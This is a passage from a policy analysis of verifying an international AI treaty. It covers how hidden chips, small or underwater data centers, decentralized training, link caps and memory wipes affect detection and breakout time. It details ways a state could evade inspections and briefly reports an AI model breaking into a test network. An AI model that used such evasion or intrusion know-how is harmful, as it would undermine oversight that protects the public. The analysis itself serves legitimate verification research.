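The low cost makes the result more serious because a state could run many attacks at once. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and the $168 paid only for chips, one attack would occupy between five and six H100s for about 15 hours, and 500,000 hidden chips could run about 90,000 attacks simultaneously. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, and most targets would differ from AISI's network. But a state that could attack tens of thousands of networks at once, with little need for skilled staff, would worry its rivals even if only a few percent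 of the attacks succeeded.

Models at this level probably do not change the balance between the United States and China on their own. But they make it harder to accept MIRI's assumption that people could safely keep using the models that existed when a treaty began. The drafters made that assumption in 2025, before AISI had seen a model break into even its weakly defended network.

### What an AI "significant quantity" would have to specify

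The IAEA could build its rules around eight kilograms of plutonium because physics largely determines how much a bomb needs, and because governments agree on what a bomb is. They have not agreed on what counts as dangerous AI. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, while a defense ministry may care more about cyberattacks, so they would consider different amounts of undetected training significant. Even for a single capability, the training FLOP needed can vary, because a cheater can substitute better methods, a stolen model or more inference.

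A usable definition would therefore have to begin with the capability that the treaty is meant to prevent and a test for recognizing it. Negotiators would then need to state what the cheater already has. The cautious assumption is the best model in existence and every known training method. Experts could then estimate the total FLOP needed to get from there to the forbidden capability, including experiments, failed runs and further training. One H100 does about 1.26 × 10^22 useful FLOP in a year, so

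*significant number of hidden H100s = total FLOP ÷ (1.26 × 10^22 × years available)*

If the total were 10^27 FLOP and the treaty had to prevent a breakout within a year, the significant number would be about 80,000 chips. If the experts' estimate of the total could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the significant number could be anywhere from 8,000 to 800,000. Inspectors might well miss 8,000 chips, and 800,000 is more than the whole secret project has in Plan A's scenario. This uncertainty is larger than the error that critics saw in the IAEA's thresholds, which they thought were several times too high.

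Better methods would keep reducing the total, so the estimate would also need an expiry date and an official with the power to revise it quickly. A treaty that allowed declared projects to advance could use a higher figure than a freeze, but would have to lower it during any pause. If running existing models was dangerous, negotiators would need a separate figure for how many copies a state could run on hidden chips.

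Negotiators could set a threshold for significant undetected training before the experts agree, as long as they accept the kind of mistake it makes more likely. A low threshold would require inspectors to look for sites they might not be able to find. With a high threshold, a government could report that verification was working while a rival finished a dangerous model on too few chips to count as significant under the treaty.

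## How much computing power could stay hidden

A state that wanted 80,000 hidden H100s, the significant number in the example above, could get them in three ways. It could hide chips before the treaty's first count, divert or smuggle them afterwards, or make new ones in an unmonitored factory.

### Counting the chips

Outsiders know much more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* reported that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

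Investigators could probably trace many of these too. The paper suggests that about a million would still be unaccounted for, and treats this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The figure is imprecise, since the paper also gives a range of hundreds of thousands to millions of chips without a known owner. A cheating government might also hide more than this, because a company can report how many chips it owns and still hide some for the government. On the other hand, Epoch looked only for large sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images, while treaty inspectors could demand sales records and compare them with the chips in each building.

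The closest evidence on chips that move after the count is Epoch's estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. The smugglers were evading American export controls, which China had no reason to enforce. Under a treaty, both governments would have promised to register their chips, though a cheating government could still protect smugglers. Many smuggled chips are presumably among those without a known owner, so adding the two estimates would count them twice.

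Diversion is easier to detect once the chips are on a register. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors choose serial numbers at random and ask the operator to show them those chips. If a state had diverted 100,000 of 20 million registered chips, inspectors who checked 600 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, as long as nobody could forge the serial numbers. Inspectors would also have to watch chips in transit or awaiting destruction.

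Secret factories are the least worrying source of hidden computing power for now. *How to Catch a GPU* does not estimate their output, but judges that nobody could build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today. Such a factory would need ASML's machines, and its chips would need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. A state might instead run undeclared machines inside a declared factory, so the 2023 paper recommends checking the building's design for secret rooms. Covert production would become easier if dangerous AI needed fewer or simpler chips. Even then, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

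If monitors could track all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began, though that search is the hardest part of their work.

### Why small data centers blend in

Scher and colleagues expect officials to locate large data centers within days or weeks, but warn that this gets harder as the allowed number of chips shrinks. The difficulty rises sharply below about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents use. *How to Catch a GPU* attributes this mainly to cooling equipment, which best distinguishes a data center from other buildings.

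| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-meter container |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller sites don't need towers. A data center classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

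Small data centers are also hard to identify from electricity records. Researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. But a site that uses 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips instead of buildings or electricity. A state could divide a large project into groups of about 5,000 chips and probably hide each group, because many existing data centers have enough power for one. The chips do not look distinctive, though some of the newest need liquid cooling, which might. New chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as those from a year earlier. At that rate, a cluster that draws 10 megawatts today could be replaced in five years by one that does the same work with about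 1 megawatt.

Tracking chips is also less intrusive, because electricity has many other uses that a government may want to keep private. But tracking works much better for future chips than for those already sold, which inspectors would still have to find by searching buildings.

### Data centers under the sea

A state might try to hide a large site where inspectors rarely look, such as underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) reviewed the underwater data centers that companies had built or announced. It also made rough calculations for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 75 to 100 sealed pods and 150 to 200 megawatts.

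Power and cooling proved manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, something interrupted the run about every three hours. Many such faults require a technician to reconnect or clean a part, and nobody can do that inside a sealed pod on the seabed. Microsoft lost fewer than 1 percent of the servers in a pod it tested off Orkney for two years, but that pod was much smaller and contained no GPUs, the type of chip used in most AI training.

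Once the site was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat in open coastal water. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but monitors would probably have to place the microphones in the other country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms make similar sounds. Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could lay the power cables for such a site, so monitors could follow those ships by satellite.

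Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would have an easier time underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. This seems right, although the calculations are accurate only to an order of magnitude and many figures for existing pods come from the companies promoting them. Monitoring cable ships would also miss a site finished before the treaty. The study considers a single large cluster, which a state may not need.

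### Training without one big site

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange updates after every batch of data. If the chips exchanged these updates over a typical home internet connection, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

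Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data. After as many as 500 steps, the sites combine their changes, and each continues from the result. This reduces the traffic by a factor of up to 500 with little loss of quality, and compressing the updates reduces it further. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates, by a simple extrapolation, that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as many FLOP as training at one.

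Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removed the original method's need for every site to wait for the slowest one. A central program combines the updates that have arrived, and the remaining groups of chips catch up later. Google simulated 2.4 million chips with frequent failures and found that sixteen separate groups spent 86 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 percent for a single group. Google wanted to keep training going when hardware failed, but the design might also let a run continue after inspectors shut down one site.

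The largest training runs done this way are still small. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identified Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo by May 2026. It used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's cap and less than a ten-thousandth of the extrapolated size of the largest run in December. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) described a mid-2026 test with a larger model, which the developers divided among 48 chips in five American data centers so that no chip had to hold it all. They stopped after about two days, at less than 10^21 FLOP. The test showed that the method could run with a model that large, but it did not produce a finished model.

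Epoch AI found that decentralized training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold. It still doubted that decentralized projects would catch up this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips. That reasoning is sound for start-ups and volunteers who pool spare computers, but it applies much less to a government that has already hidden 80,000 chips.

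Those chips would draw about 120 megawatts at a single site, and satellites would very likely find them. If they were spread over sixteen sites, each site would draw about 7.5 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade.

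### MIRI's answer to scattered clusters

MIRI's first response was its 1,280-gigabyte limit on memory in unregistered clusters. It originally said the limit would nearly double the cost of secret training, but Rahman, who works at MIRI, later put the increase at about 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A cheater could divide the model between sites, as in the Orion test, but Rahman calculates that this would reduce the model's quality and require more sites.

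MIRI would combine the limit with other measures. Rahman rated how well each would work against private groups and against states:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
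| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Rahman recommends the first four. Limiting internet speeds would burden everyone else too much. Most traffic is encrypted, so monitors would see only how much data was moving and where. No measure gets a high rating against a state, the kind of cheater that matters most in a treaty between the United States and China.

In April, MIRI argued that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that some of the technicians who visited them would report it. Rahman's simulation suggests that whether this holds depends on the size of the training run. A few dozen sites could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP within two years, and their staff might be few enough to keep the secret. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 4,700 sites, and the resulting model would only be as good as one from an efficient central run of about 2 × 10^25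 FLOP. These numbers are rough because the experiments behind them used at most sixteen copies of a model, but they suggest that spreading a run across many sites works best for runs far below the current frontier.

### Searching the power grid

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic than MIRI about electricity records. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as twenty American homes. Most businesses use much less when they are closed. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had a load about as steady as an AI cluster's. A utility could therefore pick out almost any cluster with its own meter, even though millions of customers use similar amounts of power.

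British Columbia offers a precedent for detecting hidden electricity use. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as a sixteen-chip cluster. The utility compared the power entering parts of its grid with the amounts on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

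Clusters that share a meter with a large business are harder to find. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask sixteen chips. Parshall therefore calculates how many of these sites inspectors would have to visit at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden cluster within two years.

| Size of secret run | Hidden sites of 16 chips | Random inspections per year |
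|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 130 | About 2,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 1,300 | About 270 |

By comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A larger run is easier to catch because it uses more hidden sites among the same number of candidates. Parshall's site counts are much lower than Rahman's, partly because Parshall assumes faster internet connections and no memory limit. If Rahman's higher counts are right, inspectors would need even fewer visits.

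The calculation covers only the United States, leaves out power generated off the grid, and assumes that inspectors recognize every hidden cluster they visit and can trust the meters. The method could therefore help a government police its own companies, but a cheating government could falsify the readings. A rival would need its own access to the other country's grid, which would reveal a great deal about that country's industry and create the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

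### Layers that can fail together

Mauricio Baker and four co-authors propose six layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to expose a violation on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

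Fewer layers can help find hidden chips. Sensors in a declared data center cannot detect chips in an undeclared warehouse, and many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but they concede that chips sold before the treaty are a challenge. They also say that the hardware layers need substantial research before states could rely on them. At the start of a treaty, the search for hidden chips would therefore depend heavily on people.

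Whistleblowers are useful because frontier AI projects have involved many employees. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, probably not counting the people who built and maintained the data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymous reporting and regular meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to silence anyone. A state could still staff a secret project with a small group of carefully chosen people and watch them closely.

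National technical means and other intelligence could fill some of the gap. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies instead of its own inspectors. Spies and intercepts could help inspectors choose which of thousands of ordinary buildings to visit. But other governments may be unable to check secret evidence, and countries without strong intelligence services would have to trust the United States or China to watch each other.

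Several layers provide much more protection if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each have a 50 percent chance of missing a secret project. All three will miss it one time in eight if their failures are independent, but close to one time in two if a single precaution defeats them all. Using a small, loyal team on a closed military base might defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and human spies together, because they all depend on somebody talking. A stock of chips that never entered the register would escape both random checks of serial numbers and inspections of declared sites.

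Evading one layer of verification can make another more effective. A government that built a data center underwater to hide it from satellites would need help from the few companies that know how to do this, and one of their employees might report the project.

### How the chance of discovery builds up

A search that is unlikely to succeed in any one month may still succeed eventually. If the chance of discovery each month is *p* and the months are independent, the chance of discovery within *n* months is

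*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If inspectors had a 5 percent chance of discovering a hidden AI project each month, they would have a 46 percent chance of finding it within one year and an 84 percent chance within three, so a one-year project would be slightly more likely than not to finish unnoticed. They would need a monthly chance of about 22 percent to be 95 percent likely to catch it within that year. These monthly figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the rate for hidden AI projects.

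The assumption of independence is also generous. A project that has escaped notice for two years may simply be well hidden, in which case the third year of searching will not help much. Suppose half of all secret projects are impossible to find and the other half have a 10 percent chance of discovery each month. The average chance in the first month is still 5 percent, but the results soon diverge:

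| Time | Same 5% chance for every project | Half of projects impossible to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46% | 36% |
| 3 years | 84% | 49% |
| 10 years | Over 99% | 50% |

Inspectors could improve the figures in the second column by changing their methods, for example by adding a new source of intelligence or gaining access to previously closed sites. Repeating the same search would achieve little.

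Rahman points out that cheaters have a reason to finish quickly because the risk of discovery grows over time. But a faster project needs more chips, and usually more sites. If each site had its own small, independent risk of discovery, a cheater who used twice as many sites for half as long would face about the same total risk.

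## How fast a state could break out of the limits

A secret project has to stay hidden until its work is done, and an open one has to finish before anyone can stop it. For the main training run, the time needed is

*training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)*

An H100 running at about 40 percent of its top speed does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Suppose a state wants to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap. With 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, it would need

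*10^27 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days*

If the state left the treaty and used 10 million declared chips instead, it would need

*10^27 ÷ (10^7 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or about three days*

provided it could spread one run over all of them. Ten million is about half the number of frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide in 2026, and a twentieth of the stock in Plan A's scenario. Google alone had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, according to Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* Those would finish the run in about ten days.

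The fastest breakout from a treaty that allows large inference fleets may therefore use declared chips. Both main proposals allow such fleets, since Scher and colleagues want people to keep using current AI applications and Plan A lets the number of chips grow. Finding every hidden chip would not lengthen the three-day breakout time. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, also ranks the collapse of the deal as the bigger risk. It cites a co-author's estimate of about a 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. The author's own estimate is about 20 percent for a secret project overtaking the declared ones, or coming close enough to force them to act.

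### What the formula leaves out

Three days is too short, partly because the steps of a training run have to happen in order. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and update the model, and the next step starts from the updated model. More chips can handle a bigger batch, but beyond a certain size a bigger batch hardly reduces the number of steps. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated the resulting training times for the appendix to Clymer's essay. A run on 60 trillion tokens (fragments of text), about what a run of 10^27 FLOP would normally use, would take about 12 days if each step took two seconds. In a very large cluster, each step might take five to ten seconds, so the run would take one to two months.

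These figures come from extrapolating a formula from small models to runs with up to 400 times as much data, so they give only a rough estimate of the limit. The limit would not slow the secret project, because 100,000 chips are too few to reach it.

Experiments add more time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips double the pace. Under that assumption, if experiments took a year on 100,000 chips, for example, they would take about five weeks on 10 million. With the final run included, the open breakout would take about seven weeks and the secret one 22 months. The open breakout would then be about 14 times as fast as the secret one, instead of 100 times.

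A state could also prepare before it breaks out. It might run its experiments on hidden chips for a year, then seize its declared chips for the final run, so that other governments would see only the last few weeks of the effort. If a treaty had an expiry date, preparation might be legal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that developers who were confident a treaty would not be renewed could use the time before it expired to get ready.

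If a training run proved useless at the end, the secret project would lose 290 days, while the open project would lose a few days or weeks and could try again. Both projects would also need later stages of training, in which the model learns to reason, write software or use tools. These stages add to the total FLOP, and their share varies from model to model.

### Fewer chips, or chips that are harder to use

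The simplest way to slow an open breakout is to have fewer chips. With 1 million declared chips instead of 10 million, the example run takes 29 days. But everyone would also have less computing power, and under a growth plan the declared projects would have a smaller lead over any hidden one.

Letting the stock of computing power grow shortens breakout time, even if nobody trains anything new. Gan models two countries that halt AI development while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. One starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the halt, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months at the start of the halt.

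Gan chose the numbers, some of which come from the AI Futures Project, to illustrate the mechanism and does not present them as estimates. In the model, the follower can also restart its whole research program in secret, which would be difficult with inspectors in its data centers. But it is hard to dispute that a pause gets easier to break every month if chip production continues.

If governments only switched chips off, a state could switch them back on the same day. Destroying the data centers would delay a breakout much longer. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site would take 12 months. The state would also need new chips for the rebuilt data centers.

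Plan A would destroy only the data centers built after the deal, which would be near the rival's territory. The Americans could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, but could destroy it as they left. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that sites farther from the rival would be more dangerous, because one side might seize and hold them, or neither might bother to destroy them. Each country would keep a smaller "cold storage" stock, in proportion to what it had before the deal. Once the new data centers were destroyed, the size of that stock would set the breakout time. If it were 1 million H100-equivalents, the example run would again take 29 days, or three if the destruction failed.

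Locks built into the chips are another option, but they may not slow both sides equally. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state that has secretly worked out how to disable its locks. That state could break the limits at once, while its rival might need much longer to unlock its own chips. The paper concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves, because a defecting state would get a smaller head start.

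Dispersal slows training by forcing distant chips to communicate over ordinary internet connections. Rahman's simulation of hidden clusters also shows how large this slowdown could be. Thirty-four sites of sixteen chips each would need about four times as much computation as one good cluster to produce an equally capable model, and about 4,700 sites would need twelve times as much. Some of the extra computation is needed because small sites lack the memory for a large model, so bigger sites would need less. Cutting the connection speed from 100 to 10 megabits per second also raises the cost of the cheapest hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion.

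Ten million chips would fill 625,000 such sites, far more than the simulation covers or anyone could inspect. Dispersing the chips would also make them harder to disable in a crisis. MIRI's draft would instead gather chips into fewer places.

### Slower links between racks

An agreement could get some of the benefit of dispersal while keeping the chips together. During training, the racks of chips in a data center exchange updates to the model over very fast cables. A rack used only for inference, which means running the model for customers, needs to receive questions and send answers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, training needs about 100 gigabytes per second in and out of each group of chips, and inference about one megabyte per second. Inspectors could remove the fast cables and cap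 the remaining links at a speed that suits inference.

Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes per second for each rack. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, has an update of about one terabyte if each number takes one byte. Then

*10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours*

Ordinary training exchanges an update every few seconds, so it would practically stop.

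Low-communication training, which exchanges updates rarely, would cope better. The Covenant-72B training run exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them about 146-fold from four bytes per number. With the same methods, each exchange for a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes at the capped speed. If a step takes 10 seconds, the racks would compute for five minutes and then wait for 46, roughly a tenfold slowdown.

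That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Covenant-72B trained about 20 copies of a much smaller model, while a frontier data center would hold thousands, and that many copies might learn poorly from such rare and compressed exchanges. But the cheater could also exchange updates even less often. With an exchange every 500 steps, a standard setting for DiLoCo, the racks would compute for 83 minutes between exchanges and could send the previous update while they did. If the model still learned well, the cap would barely slow training.

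A tighter cap leaves more margin. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest one megabyte per second, which would make the 30-step method about 90 times slower. They expect a reasonable limit to slow training about 100-fold. In July 2026, they published a small test on four Nvidia A100 chips in two servers. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text questions took about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to the proposed cap, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. A DiLoCo run that synchronized every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still stood out because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

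An alarm set at one megabyte per second would therefore catch a careless cheater, but a careful one could send the same 100 gigabytes at just under the limit in about 28 hours. The model in the test had only 8 billion parameters, and one with a trillion would need about five months for the same number of exchanges. The limit would still be a serious obstacle at that size, though better compression would weaken it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, where a state could easily falsify the readings.

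In this example, the 100-fold slowdown would stretch the open run from three days to 290, the same length as the secret run on 100,000 hidden chips. Slowing the declared chips further would achieve little, because the state would finish sooner by using the hidden ones.

Clymer's more basic objection is that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successful attempts at tasks, is mostly inference, which the cap permits. A cheater could generate attempts on its declared chips, slip the most useful ones out among ordinary answers, and compute the updates on hidden chips. It would then have to load each new version of the model back through the slow link. At 100 kilobytes per second, a 3-gigabyte section of a model takes about eight hours to load, whereas updates are usually a few minutes apart. Clymer thinks training could tolerate the delay and concludes that link limits alone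 would hardly slow it.

He assumes that the cheater has hidden 5 percent of its chips, which is not far from Plan A's own estimate. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power, or about 3 percent of the 33 million chips implied for China in the scenario. Smuggling attempts is the weaker part of the cheater's plan. Clymer expects that only about 1 percent could leave the declared servers unnoticed, and the evidence he cites suggests that learning already gets worse when a model uses fewer than one attempt in sixteen. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, so their results can't settle the disagreement.

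In an open breakout from link limits, the state would expel the inspectors and restore the fast links. Restoring them might take hours if the limit was a software setting. If the inspectors had taken the cables and switches out of the country, the state would have to obtain replacements and install them at many sites at once. Builders have completed a whole data center in about four months, so reconnecting an existing one should take less time. Link limits could therefore add weeks or a few months to an open breakout, but they are more useful for stopping a state from training secretly on declared chips.

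### Wiping memory

Racks that rarely exchange updates must store what they learn between exchanges. Inspectors could make the operator overwrite each rack's memory and reload an approved model. This would erase anything the rack had not yet sent out, and a cheater would have to load its own model back in through the slow link. Clymer proposes wiping the memory every few minutes, which is far too often for an eight-hour upload to finish.

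Nobody can wipe a rack that quickly yet. Tests by samdorey in *Memory Wipes* suggest that wiping one of Nvidia's GB200 systems would take about 24 hours, mostly because of its disks. One drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 while filling a terabyte. Without disks, the estimate falls to about 43 minutes, so data centers would probably have to keep disks outside the racks. Both estimates scale up measurements from smaller hardware.

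A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up 3 percent of a rack's time but leave the cheater long enough to load its model. A wipe every four hours would interrupt the loading but take up 18 percent of the rack's time, a heavy loss for a company with customers to serve. The cheater might respond by dividing its model into smaller sections, since a one-gigabyte section loads in under three hours.

Clymer guesses that wipes every few minutes would delay a cheater by at least a year, because it would need that long to invent training methods that avoid them. He expects the same delay from checks that account for more than 95 percent of a server's work, or that leave less than 0.01 percent of its output free to carry hidden data. His estimate excludes periods when AI systems do much of the research. Rendall and colleagues thought an early form of that was already visible in October 2026, so the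 one-year estimate looks optimistic. A state that broke out openly would end the wipes along with the inspections.

### Starting from an existing model

The total in the formula is the FLOP a state still has to do, and a state rarely starts from nothing. If the largest run of December 2026 was about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, as Epoch AI's growth rate implies, a secret project with 100,000 chips would need nearly five years to repeat it. Methods would have advanced by then, and many of the chips would have failed. A project with a copy of the finished model could skip that run. The table compares starting points, using 10^26 FLOP as an illustrative amount of further training.

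| Starting point | FLOP left | 100,000 hidden chips | 10 million declared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, aiming for the late-2026 frontier | 6 × 10^27 | 4.8 years | 17 days |
| Run of 10^27 FLOP, paused at 80 percent | 2 × 10^26 | 58 days | 14 hours |
| Frontier model, owned or stolen | 10^26 | 29 days | 7 hours |

These times leave out experiments and the minimum number of steps, so a cheater would need much longer than the shortest ones. The gain is largest for a secret project, because it lets a modest number of chips do the work.

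The United States already has frontier models, and China has models not far behind, so either could start from an existing model and train it further. Rahman notes that the initial training is the hardest stage to spread over slow connections, and that improving a model's reasoning or coding afterwards is relatively easy. Dispersal and link limits therefore give the least protection against a state that starts from an existing model. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, part of a draft treaty on the website of a 2025 book, counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Under this rule, a developer could not retrain an old model on a huge scale and call it a new run to claim a higher limit, but a cheating state would ignore the rule.

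A state without a frontier model might steal one by copying its weights, the final values of its parameters. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which an insider could carry out on a single drive. Copying them over a network capped at 100 kilobytes per second would take almost four months, so the limits that slow training would also slow this kind of theft. If the stolen model already had the forbidden capability, the state would need only enough chips to run it, with no further training.

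The thief benefits more if it also knows how the model was trained, because it can then continue developing it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much progress secret projects could use under different rules, counting both weights and methods. About 38 percent of progress would leak if companies published almost all of their methods, 24 percent if only selected auditors could see the methods, and 7 percent under the strictest secrecy. These are one author's guesses, and they assume that even the most open companies would protect 90 percent of the progress in their weights. The secret project in Plan A's scenario is slow partly because this protection works.

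The treaty itself could shorten a breakout by leaving a state with a partly trained model. Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty would let an international agency halt a training run if monitoring showed worrying capabilities. Developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which training can resume, and the agency could ask to see them. But the developer would still have its own copies, and the work already done would count toward a breakout, just as Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium does. The agency would also be most likely to order a pause when a model was close to doing something dangerous, which is when the least work would remain. To restore the full breakout time, the agency would have to make sure that every copy of the last checkpoint was gone.

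## Whether detection would leave time to respond

After inspectors find a forbidden AI project, governments still have to agree on what was found and act before the training ends. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). He argued that the debate over a nuclear test ban focused too much on catching violations. A government that expects to be caught may still cheat, he wrote, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

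Iklé's RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) considers four consequences that a cheater might fear: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the treaty, and military measures that go further. As Roberts recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001), Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones.

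He also saw a weakness in merely restoring the balance. A cheater who escapes notice wins, and one who gets caught is no worse off than before, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even." Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that other states both discover the cheating and answer it in time, *G* the cheater's gain if they don't, and *P* the penalty if they do. Leaving aside the cost of the attempt, cheating is a bad bet when

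*q × P > (1 − q) × G*

Suppose *G* is 40. If inspectors catch 90 percent of cheaters and governments always respond in time, any penalty above 4.4 is enough. If governments respond in time only half the time, *q* falls to 45 percent and the penalty has to exceed 49, even though inspectors catch just as many cheaters. If the response only undoes the cheater's gain, *P* is zero and the cheater always gains on average.

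Inspections can also reduce *G*. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) treats this effect as separate from the chance of detection. In AI, for example, if inspections make a state scatter its chips across small sites, they reduce what it can train, even if inspectors never find any of the sites.

The historical record mostly supports Iklé. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea's nuclear program. Fear of detection had some effect on Germany and Iraq but stopped none of the four governments from cheating. The Soviet Union built its radar even though others were likely to see it, because it assumed it could tolerate the American response. The study covers only cases of cheating, so it cannot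 show how often fear of a response deters governments from cheating.

### From a first sign to an answer

The Krasnoyarsk case also shows that governments can move slowly even when the evidence is a radar ten stories high. An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, analysts concluded that the Soviets had been building it for several years. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987) puts the delay at about 18 months and says American intelligence did not know to look for such a radar.

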